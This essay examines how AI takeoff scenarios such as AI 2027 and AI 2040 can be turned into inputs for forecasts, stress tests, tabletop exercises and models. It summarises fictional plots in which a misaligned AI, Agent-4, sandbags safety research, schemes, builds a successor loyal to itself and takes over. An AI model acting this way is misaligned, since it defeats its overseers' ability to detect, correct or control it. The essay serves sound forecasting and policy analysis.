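# Using narrative AI takeoff scenarios as inputs to simulations and stress tests

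## What a takeoff scenario is and what is done with it

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond human ability. A takeoff scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of one way this could happen. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Economists, game organisers and AI researchers also use the dates, speeds and events from such stories as inputs to calculations, financial stress tests, wargames and laboratory simulations.

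The idea of a takeoff rests on a feedback loop. AI research consists of tasks such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI systems can already do some of these tasks. If they come to do all of them, research should go faster, the next system should arrive sooner, and that system should speed up research again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, told the law and national security publication Lawfare that AI systems were writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI but had not fully automated the research. He said nobody knows how much faster research would go after full automation.

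A takeoff ends in superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defined in the same interview as AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, as a single person can. People disagree about whether AGI already exists.

Forecasters quantify the loop with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that a multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which they estimate supply about half of current progress, while growing computing power supplies the other half. A multiplier of 4 therefore only roughly doubles the overall pace. The rapid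 progress from a high multiplier also may not last. If the cost of training a system of a given quality halves every year with human researchers alone, and they would run into hard limits after five to ten more years, a multiplier of 100 would halve the cost every 3.65 days but bring the research to the same limits after about 18 to 37 days.

Some of the vocabulary comes from modelling and planning. A quantitative model is a set of rules, usually equations, that turns inputs into outputs, though AI researchers also use "model" to mean a trained AI system. A parameter is a number or distribution that a model or game takes as given, such as a growth rate or a rival's lag in months. In a stress test, someone assumes harsh conditions and checks what holds up under them. For example, a bank supervisor assumes a deep recession and checks whether a bank would still have enough capital. A tabletop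 exercise is a discussion-based game in which people play the actors in a scenario and make decisions turn by turn.

### The plot of AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose domestic rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 it has a progress multiplier of 1.5. In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 (the numbers that make up the trained system). In March Agent-2's successor, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder, meaning that it does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Each system now helps build the next, and the multiplier rises from 4 in March to 10 in June and about 50 in September, when Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research.

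Agent-4 has also developed goals of its own, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. In October a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese project two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, governments give it more and more control over the economy and the military, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off, returns to systems whose reasoning humans can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. The world then prospers, with a very small group controlling the AI.

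The race version has four milestones over nine months: the superhuman coder (March 2027), an AI that matches the best humans at all the thinking in AI research (August), one vastly better than the best human researcher (November), and superintelligence (December). In its *Summary*, the AI Futures Project gives them multipliers of 4, 25, 250 and 2,000, respectively.

### How the authors wrote it

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained why he and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 as a story. Many people had claimed that some kind of AI takeover could happen, he said, but few had worked out what it would look like. He also said that a concrete scenario gives critics something to disagree with and that readers find it more pressing than an abstract argument. On the scenario's website, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that concrete predictions and public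 disagreements make it possible to judge years later who was right.

AI 2027 starts with the period up to mid-2025 and was written forwards from there, by asking what would happen next until the story reached an ending. The draft was scrapped and restarted many times. AI 2027 reports that it was written with no particular ending in mind. The race ending came first, and the slowdown branch was added afterwards, from roughly the same premises, to show a more hopeful outcome too. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the text, and over 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts in a livelier style.

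Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote a second ending partly because they feared a single one would make them look more certain of disaster than they were. While writing it, they tried to produce a good outcome in which solving the safety problem took longer than two or three months of slowing down, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions that made such a story realistic. Lifland agreed with the interviewer that the published slowdown ending therefore relies on a good deal of luck.

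Alongside the narrative, the team published quantitative supplements on computing power, timelines (when AI reaches a given ability), takeoff speed, the goals that AI systems might acquire, and security. According to Lifland, the team did much of the computing-power forecast early and carried it into the story largely unchanged. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the takeoff to 2028 or making it twice as slow would have meant rewriting large parts of the text, so the team made few changes. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two supplements mainly explain the reasoning behind a story that already existed. This matters to anyone who borrows a date from *AI 2027*, because some of its numbers came from a calculation and others are judgements for which the team supplied a calculation afterwards.

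The year in the title has caused misunderstandings. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had explained this from the start, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the team kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that it runs faster than about four fifths of the futures the team thought possible.

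Kokotajlo and colleagues are also less confident about the later parts of their story. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI begins to change the speed of AI research, and they think AI progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe.

Many of the details in *AI 2027* are individually improbable, and Lifland and his co-authors knew it. Lifland guessed that they had assigned a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals their fictional AI develops. They wrote down something specific anyway because a vaguer statement, though safer, would have been less useful. However, a story made only of likely steps would be too calm. Lifland gave the example of an event that has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the likeliest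 outcome every month will always leave it out, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is about one half (if the months are independent). Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably still had too few wild events.

### Two later scenarios

In July 2026 the same group published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). It describes what they think should happen, whereas *AI 2027* described what they thought would happen. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI companies have to let outsiders see their research, and the two governments control where chips go. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents controlling chips as fairly easy because few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, so the governments can order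 them to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. The later chapters are therefore a conditional forecast, which describes what would follow if the plan were adopted without claiming that it will be. Its authors also used the writing to test their proposal. In this method, which they call scenario scrutiny, someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds, and sees where the attempt breaks down. They believe that most AI policy proposals would fail this test. Within a month of publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regretted having almost nothing important happen in their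 own scenario before the deal with China, because serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first and make the deal easier to reach.

The other scenario came from finance. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and Alap Shah published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI agents have replaced large numbers of white-collar workers and consumer spending has collapsed. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the essay as highly speculative financial fiction, and its preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". Even so, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay was partly responsible for that week's fall in the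 market.

Other writers prefer several short scenarios to one long one. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against all of them.

### From a story to a result

A takeoff story can be used in several kinds of exercise. A modeller can put its milestones and speeds into an equation and compute how long the takeoff would last. An economist or bank supervisor can use its job losses and falling incomes to estimate how many loans would go bad. A game organiser can have people play the president, the company's chief executive or the Chinese leadership from a chosen date in the story, as the AI Futures Project does from April 2027. An experimenter can describe the situation in a prompt, the instructions given to an AI model, and record what the model does.

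The exercise produces a definite result, such as a number of months, a sum of money, a war that broke out in the third hour of a game, or a count of how often an AI model disobeyed. Even if the exercise was run carefully, it is unclear what the result tells us, because the starting conditions came from a story. Its authors chose some of those conditions because the evidence supported them, some because a plot needs specific details, and a few because changing them would have been too much work.

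## Deciding what the exercise is meant to show

How much a result tells us depends on the purpose of the exercise. People use takeoff scenarios to illustrate a possibility, stress-test a mechanism or validate a forecast. Each purpose needs different evidence, and a sound exercise done for one purpose is misleading if reported as serving another.

An illustration shows what a possibility would look like, but not how likely it is. Someone who has heard only that AI companies might lose control of their systems can learn from a story who would have to make decisions, what evidence they would have and what they would argue about. The events in the story have to be possible and consistent with each other and with the known facts.

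In a mechanism stress test, analysts assume the scenario's conditions and examine whether a causal link, plan or institution holds up under them. A bank supervisor can test for a deep recession without expecting one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommend a similar approach to AGI forecasts. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also explain that governments have made little use of forecasts because officials who learn that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Probability still matters, because planners cannot prepare for everything and have to judge which conditions are plausible enough to justify the expense.

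The result also has to come from something other than the scenario's author, such as an equation, a bank's loan book or a group of players. If the author chooses both the conditions and the outcome, the exercise is mostly another illustration.

Forecast validation compares a scenario's dated claims with what happened, to judge the forecast or the model behind it. The claims need to be precise enough to be proved wrong, and there need to be many of them, because one correct claim may be luck. According to Sarma and colleagues, AGI forecasting still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to show how reliable its forecasters are, and its most influential models still lack independent validation.

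| Use | Question | Evidence needed | What would count against it | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | What could this look like? | A coherent story that fits known facts | A contradiction or an impossible step | Events could go roughly like this |
| Mechanism stress test | If these conditions held, would this link, plan or institution hold up? | A result that the storyteller does not control, and repeats with changed conditions | The link, plan or institution fails under the assumed conditions | If these conditions arise, expect it to hold (or fail) |
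| Forecast validation | Did the dated claims come true? | Precise claims made in advance, and the outcomes | More misses than the stated probabilities allow | The forecast, or the model behind it, deserves more (or less) trust |

### One passage used in three ways

In the September 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. The safety team has two main pieces of evidence. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been holding back on purpose, and measurements of its internal activity suggest it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3.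 Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese developer, is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead.

As an illustration, the passage shows how a race could make safety harder. A company could have real but inconclusive warnings, and a rival close enough to give its leaders a reason to carry on. A reader can accept this without thinking it likely, and can object if the details do not fit together. The two-month gap is a good detail to check. In August DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power and a progress multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. In October the gap is still two months. This could happen, since OpenBrain had a multiplier of 10 in June and DeepCent may be repeating its path two months later. But with half the computing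 power, DeepCent would need another advantage to keep up. If nobody could suggest one, the two-month figure would have to change, although the general situation would still make sense.

A stress test could use the same conditions to examine a company rule under which OpenBrain restricts an AI system only after proof that it is sabotaging safety work. The rule fails here, and the slowdown ending helps to show why. In that ending, the committee first cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Researchers then question the isolated copies and catch them contradicting one another, which gives them the evidence to justify shutting Agent-4 off. A company that waited for proof would be waiting for evidence it could get only by imposing the restriction. The test supports the conclusion that a rule requiring proof comes too late when warnings are this ambiguous, but it gives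 no reason to expect such warnings in 2027.

The two-month lag may be a critical assumption, meaning that changing it would change the result of the exercise. The committee might find it much easier to pause with a lead of a year. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a story that branches off from *AI 2027*, instead gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each one month behind. OpenBrain's leaders would then have a commercial reason to refuse a pause even if China were far behind. Anyone who tests a rule against the original passage should also test it against this version.

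Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the committee's vote both ways, and neither outcome is evidence about what a real committee would do.

Forecast validation isn't possible yet, because in December 2026 these months are still in the future. Once they have passed, someone can check whether an American company had an AI better than every human at AI research by September 2027, and whether its closest Chinese rival was about two months behind. Even if both claims come true, the story's explanation for them may be wrong. In the story, the gap is small because China stole Agent-2, but a Chinese developer could instead catch up through its own research. A wrong date would not invalidate the finding about rules that demand proof, which would still apply if a company first faced this dilemma in 2031.

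The discovery of Agent-4's sabotage is harder to score. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that it is "very plausible" such scheming would go unnoticed. An October 2027 without a scandal would therefore be little evidence that the AI was well-behaved, since a misaligned one might not have been caught.

### Which parts of AI 2027 are predictions

Kokotajlo and colleagues write in their introduction that their "goal is predictive accuracy", and also that being concrete means "depicting one of many possible futures". These statements are compatible, although a sceptic could suspect them of counting the hits as forecasts and the misses as illustrations. Anyone's best guess about a long sequence of events will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and it can still be the best guess available. In practice, though, a reader cannot easily tell which sentences are part of the forecast and which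 merely fill a gap in the plot.

In a 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland said the team tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail, though they never worked out exactly what they were optimising for. They wrote what they thought most likely on the most important points, which were the rough timing, the misalignment of the AIs and the government's growing involvement. Much of the rest, such as the AIs' particular goals, was filler.

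Some of the most dramatic material is also among the less certain. In the race ending, about two years pass between superintelligence and the killing of almost everyone, but Lifland told AXRP that the team did not feel strongly about this interval or think much about its exact length. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50 per cent, and said that many of the authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story. A critic who treats the extinction as the team's firm prediction would therefore be judging them on an outcome that Lifland considers less likely than not, even after an AI takeover.

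The slowdown ending is closer to a conditional forecast than to a prediction of what will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the same committee meeting and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They say that the result makes optimistic technical assumptions and that they do not endorse many of the choices in it. They also say more than once that it is not a recommendation.

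Readers have not always kept to these labels. *se gyges response to ai 2027* includes the complaint that, whatever the intention, people generally take the scenario as a recommendation, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe development.

Blaming the team for having several aims seems unfair, since a forecast can also start a debate. But anyone who reuses the story has to sort its parts first. The rough date of the takeoff can go into a validation exercise, the two-month lag can serve as an assumption in a stress test, and the biological weapon can usually be left out. Other scenario writers avoid the problem by making no single prediction. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, describes them as a map of plausible futures for decisions under deep uncertainty. Progress stalls in some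 of the scenarios and explodes in others, so it would make no sense to score all five as forecasts.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains how to test a policy by writing a story in which it succeeds, as the group did with its own plan in *AI 2040*. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Scenario scrutiny is meant to check and strengthen one plan, whereas scenario planning explores a range of possible futures.

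Some proposals turn out to have little content. Supporters of democratic, multinational AGI development may not know who would do what, and writing a story forces them to decide. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining displaced workers may have made sense in earlier waves of automation, but in a story about AI that can do all knowledge work, the writer has to say which jobs these people will move to and how soon AI will do those as well. "Beat China" doesn't say what to do after winning. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do in the year before China catches up.

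A plan may also rest on an unnoticed assumption that an important actor will ignore its own interests. For example, two countries that have just been racing each other will probably look for ways out of a treaty, so a story about the treaty has to include their attempts. One reader objected that national interest is a poor guide to leaders such as Trump, who may act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied in the comments that the equilibrium question is only a sanity check. It counts against a plan that needs a major actor to defy its incentives, but an advocate may still argue that the actor will do so. Another reader pointed out that every scenario takes for granted who has the authority to decide, overrule others and enforce the decision. The committee's power to stop Agent-4 is one such assumption.

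The AI Futures Project's best example comes from its own scenario, *AI 2040*. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either country had a superhuman coder. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that neither side was cheating, and that much of this technology did not exist. So it added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story. The group says this also changed its view of which policies should have priority now.

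The other main example is a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause. The post applies this law to the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 or give up its lead. The law may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it doesn't resolve this choice, so the post concludes that liability misses the important part of the problem. It concedes that someone who worries mainly about malicious use has a different scenario in mind, in which courts still work and the threat of damages changes what companies do. It also grants that liability may be useful as part of a larger package. For policies with this more modest aim, the post recommends finding a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how much the writer had to change the main story to get there.

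I​n my reading of the method, the two examples do not carry equal weight.

The verification problem does not depend on the dates or characters in *AI 2040*, because any plan with a verified pause first needs a way to verify it. The failure of liability depends heavily on which scenario is chosen and where the story begins. By October 2027, the decisions that a liability law might have influenced, such as how carefully to train and test Agent-3, have already been made. A fairer test would begin when the law takes effect and follow its consequences.

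A failed attempt may mean that the policy is bad, that no policy would help in that scenario, or that the writer missed an idea someone else would have had. Lifland's team could not write a more robust good ending for *AI 2027* because every route they tried seemed unrealistic to them. That is useful to know, but it does not prove that no route exists. Putting a rival policy, or no policy at all, through the same story would help. If everything fails, the result is better evidence about the scenario than about the policy.

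A scenario that ends in success proves even less, because the writer supplies both the conditions and the outcome. Only the need for consistency, the writer's own sense of what is plausible, and outside critics can prevent a convenient ending. The AI Futures Project accepts that a good policy needs more than a plausible success story, but treats such a story as a minimum requirement. It compares this to a construction firm, which has to submit a blueprint to be considered for a contract but does not win the contract just by submitting one. The comparison slightly overstates how well scenarios can be checked. An engineer can check a blueprint's load calculations against well-understood physics, but nobody has an equally good way to check whether the Chinese leadership would sign a treaty. Tabletop exercises partly solve the problem of convenient endings, since each player pursues the interests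 of one actor and no single author controls them all.

*AI 2040* shows how much can depend on what the writer assumes. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that America is wise in this story "by narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably. The story can therefore help readers judge whether China might accept the deal and whether the deal could survive cheating, but not whether an American government would propose it. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned this untested part, asking why a government so alarmed about AI would not simply take over the companies.

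Incentives also make honest scrutiny rare. The AI Futures Project suggests that people avoid testing their own policies because they might find uncomfortable problems, and that testing a rival's policy is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. When people do test a policy, its supporters have a reason to choose an easy scenario and its opponents a hard one.

The AI Futures Project concedes that its method has several drawbacks. A story does not show which parts its author is sure of, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Readers may then argue about details that do not affect the conclusion, although footnotes and supplements can help. A scenario also takes longer to read than a list of principles, so a busy official still needs the list. Writers may become more confident without resolving the points they glossed over, and outside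 reviewers can catch only some of these. The group thinks the biggest risk may be attachment to one scenario, partly because events that are easy to imagine seem more likely. Even the best guess about the future may be improbable, so the group recommends writing many scenarios and choosing policies that would also work in other plausible worlds.

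## Turning a story into variables and numbers

To put the sentence "OpenBrain is ahead" into an equation, someone has to decide what the company is ahead in, by how much, in which unit and on which date. These choices can change a result as much as the equations do, and people who see only the finished model may never learn about them.

A passage of *AI 2027* about March 2027 shows what the work involves. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe huge datacentres running day and night. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because there are other bottlenecks and each extra coder adds less than the last. A modeller could work through the passage in seven steps:

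1. List the claims, including those the writers only imply. Here they imply that OpenBrain can run 200,000 copies and still have enough chips for experiments.
2. Sort the claims into premises, causal links, outcomes and colour. The number of copies and their speed are premises, the bottlenecks are a causal link, the fourfold speed-up is an outcome, and the datacentres running through the night are colour.
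3. Name a variable, a unit and a date for every premise and outcome. "Research gets faster" becomes "the leading American company's algorithmic progress in March 2027, as a multiple of its pace without AI".
4. Replace single values with ranges, and write down whether each end comes from data, from another forecast or from judgement.
5. State which variables move together. The number of copies and the number of experiments both depend on OpenBrain's total computing power, so a simulation should not draw them independently.
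6. Check that the values can all hold at once. In June OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies, so 200,000 copies in March should leave plenty for experiments.
7. Keep a record of everything left out. OpenBrain retains its human engineers because they are good at managing the AIs, and a model with a single number for labour has no place for that.

Whether a number from the story should be an input or a calculated result depends on the exercise. Someone modelling the speed of a takeoff wants to calculate the fourfold speed-up, whereas a wargame organiser can take it as given. If a modeller fixes both the 200,000 copies and the fourfold speed-up as inputs, doubling the number of copies won't change the result, which wrongly implies that the size of the AI workforce doesn't matter.

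### Four numbers from AI 2027

The table applies these steps to four of the story's best-known numbers. The ranges are starting points for an exercise based on the story, and anyone with better data should change them.

| Claim in the story | Parameter | Range | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies are 3–9 months behind OpenBrain | Closest rival's lag, in months | 1–12 | Whether to compare public releases or internal systems |
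| Agent-1 took 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ | Operations in the largest training run by the end of 2025 | 1 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁷ | How much ability the extra computing buys |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026 | Progress multiplier, early 2026 | 1–2 | How a company would measure it |
| Agent-4 makes algorithmic progress about 50 times faster | Progress multiplier, September 2027 | 10–250 | How long it lasts |

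The lag looks like the simplest of the four. Its lower end comes from a footnote in which Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had something similar internally for months. The upper end is the point at which the Centre for Future Generations stops calling an American lead over China narrow.

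A month of lag also represents more progress when research is faster. In mid-2026 China's fictional DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain, whose multiplier is about 1.5, so the gap is roughly nine months of algorithmic progress at the human pace. In August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over those two months, so the gap in ability has grown to between 20 and 50 months of human-paced progress. Game designers need the calendar lag to model when DeepCent will reach a given milestone, and the gap in ability to model whose cyberweapons are better.

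Training compute, the number of additions and multiplications a computer performs to train a system, has a clear unit, but it is easy to copy the wrong figure. In AI 2027, Agent-1 took 200 times as many operations as GPT-4. AI 2027 also says that OpenBrain's new datacentres could train a model with 10²⁸ operations, which it calls "a thousand times more than GPT-4", but dividing 10²⁸ by GPT-4's 2×10²⁵ operations gives 500.

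Estimates from the Centre for Future Generations can help set the range. The Centre takes Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest training run of 2024, and assumes growth of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year. That gives about 1.2 × 10²⁷ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025, well below the figure for Agent-1. That date has passed, so anyone starting an exercise now should look for estimates of actual training runs. The size of a training run is still a poor guide to capability by itself. The Centre points out that two futures can have training runs of similar size and very different capabilities, depending on the quality of the algorithms and data.

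The 1.5-fold speed-up is the best defined of the four. It includes the time that experiments take to run, and it corresponds to overall progress about 1.25 times as fast, since computing power grows at its usual pace. A value of 1 would mean that AI gives no net help, and the latest Agent-1 reaches 2 by January 2027. The speed-up is hard to measure because a company that uses AI throughout its research has no identical company doing the same research without AI to compare itself with.

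Agent-4's progress multiplier and the speed at which each copy thinks compared with a human are both about 50, but they are different quantities. A modeller who confuses them would conclude that faster thinking turns into faster progress one for one. In the story, progress speeds up by more than the amount of thinking does. Between March and September, the AI workforce grows from 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed to 300,000 at 50 times, which is 2.5 times as much thinking, while the multiplier rises from 4 to 50, or 12.5 times. Most of the increase must therefore come from better thinking, such as a better choice of experiments, which the narrative doesn't quantify separately.

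The range of 10 to 250 is based on the fivefold uncertainty that Kokotajlo and colleagues attach to 2027. This is a rough substitute, because their estimate covers the pace of AI progress over the whole year, not the multiplier of one system. They also write that OpenBrain will "soon" reach the limits of Agent-4's design. At a year of algorithmic progress per week, reading "soon" as twelve weeks instead of four adds eight years of progress.

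Drawing these four values separately would be a mistake, because they depend on each other. If AI gave researchers no help in early 2026, a 50-fold speed-up eighteen months later becomes harder to believe. Computing power also limits the later multiplier, because OpenBrain needs chips to test its ideas. A simple remedy is to write slow, middle and fast sets of values, choosing the values in each set together. A more ambitious modeller can specify how strongly each pair of values is correlated, though nobody has data from past takeoffs to estimate the correlations.

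### Five futures as GDP paths

Turning a story into a single curve can involve many small decisions, as one published example shows. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how widely writers disagree about AI's effect on the economy by drawing each of five works as a path of world GDP per person. This is the value of everything the world produces in a year divided by its population.

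The works are *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner; an economic model of the transition to AGI by Korinek and Suh; a Goldman Sachs report; a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu; and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All five paths start from the same trend, a straight line that O'Neill and colleagues fitted to the logarithm of GDP per person from 1950 to 2024. A slope of β gives an annual growth rate of e^β − 1, which came to 2.07 per cent. The last column of the table compounds the growth rates the researchers chose.

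| Source | Claim | Path | GDP per person in 2050 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade | Trend to 2026, 15 per cent in 2027, 30 per cent from 2028 | About 490 |
| Korinek and Suh | Full automation over 20 years, with growth reaching 18 per cent | Steady rise to 18 per cent by 2045, then constant | About 15 |
| Goldman Sachs | 7 per cent more GDP over ten years | 2.74 per cent until 2035, then trend | 1.8 |
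| Acemoglu | Roughly 0.9–1.6 per cent more US GDP over ten years | 2.19 per cent from 2026 | 1.7 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Ordinary growth, then sudden extinction | Korinek and Suh's path to 2030, then zero | 0 |

Several of these numbers come from the conversion, not the sources. Aschenbrenner's phrase "by the end of the decade" became 2028, after a transitional year at 15 per cent. Delaying both steps by two years would reduce the 2050 figure from about 490 to about 300. The path also leaves out multiple doublings a year, which Aschenbrenner thought quite possible. Acemoglu's estimate was for the United States over ten years, but here it applies to the whole world with no end date, while the Goldman Sachs boost stops after 2035. This inconsistency barely changes the chart, but it could matter in a longer calculation.

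The extinction path departs furthest from its source. Its growth claim comes from a 2021 online discussion in which Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. O'Neill and colleagues replaced the constant 5 per cent with Korinek and Suh's rising path and put the end in 2031, a year that does not appear in the quotation. The final value is also odd, because GDP per person is undefined when the population is zero. The line works on a chart meant to show a catastrophe, but it would be useless as an input to an economic model because its only economic information comes from Korinek and Suh's scenario.

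The most serious loss is in the Korinek and Suh path. In their scenario, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. GDP per person keeps growing throughout because it includes the income of the machines' owners. A bank that used this GDP path to test its mortgages would see rising incomes and conclude that its borrowers were safe.

The chart still works as an illustration, because the gap between 1.7 and 490 remains under any reasonable change to the details. O'Neill and colleagues published the quotations, dates and growth rates behind each curve, which is why readers can find these problems. Anyone reusing the curves should go back to the quotations first.

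### Story and simulation

Converting a story into numbers doesn't test the story unless the writers use the results to revise it. If the numbers can't all be true together, the modeller can quietly adjust them and leave the text unchanged. Environmental researchers avoid this with a method called story-and-simulation. Experts and people affected by the problem write storylines, modellers translate them into inputs and run their models, and the writers revise the storylines based on the outputs. The cycle can repeat several times.

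The method owes much to Joseph Alcamo, an environmental systems researcher at the University of Kassel. His 2001 report for the European Environment Agency, *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments*, compares earlier scenario exercises. The European Commission had written five stories about what Europe might be like in 2010, without using a model. Users of the IMAGE climate model had produced at least 17 purely quantitative scenarios. Other groups, including the one that wrote greenhouse gas scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, combined stories with quantitative scenarios. Stories can cover things that are hard to calculate, such as the quality of government, and let people who don't build models contribute. *The Story- and Simulation approach* (Onigkeit, Alcamo and Luebkert-Alcamo, 2011) describes a project in the Jordan River region in which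 scientists and local stakeholders planned together for a widening gap between water supply and demand.

The best-known product of this tradition is the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five descriptions of how the world might develop over the twenty-first century. *The roads ahead* explains how O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015) wrote the narratives. They first decided how difficult it should be in each world to cut emissions and to adapt to a changed climate. Four worlds cover the combinations of high and low difficulty, and the fifth falls in the middle. They then asked experts which features of a society make these tasks harder, combined the features into a story for each world, and checked whether the story implied the intended difficulties. If it did not, they revised it.

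The experts' answers covered six areas: population, human development, the economy and lifestyles, institutions, technology, and the environment. Eighteen reviewers wrote 38 pages of comments on a draft. At this stage the tables contained mostly words. For instance, the pathway called "Sustainability" has relatively low population growth and high urbanisation. "Regional rivalry" has low urbanisation and slow economic growth, while "Fossil-fueled development" has high economic growth.

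Other specialists turned the narratives into numbers for population, education, urbanisation and GDP. The *SSP Study Protocol* from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, written for teams there and elsewhere, combines each narrative with these numbers. The teams put them into models of energy, land use and emissions, and climate modellers then used the results. According to the climate news site Carbon Brief, the pathways without new climate policy lead to between 3.1 and 5.1 °C of warming by 2100.

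A word like "low" can obscure differences between groups. Population growth in "Regional rivalry" is low in rich countries and high in poor ones. A single world figure might be close to that of a milder future, even though the burden would fall on very different people. The team therefore set separate values for each group of countries. A takeoff modeller has the same problem with "unemployment rises", which could mean a small rise everywhere or a collapse of employment in a few professions whose members have large mortgages.

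Because the climate team started from the outcomes, the difficulties each world faces are design choices rather than findings. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the links between social conditions and those difficulties as their best current hypotheses, which later studies will test. They had also noticed that users of earlier sets often picked one scenario as the most likely, whatever the designers intended. Other designers had tried to prevent this by offering an even number of scenarios, so that none was in the middle. This team instead included an explicit middle pathway and warned that it was no more likely than the rest.

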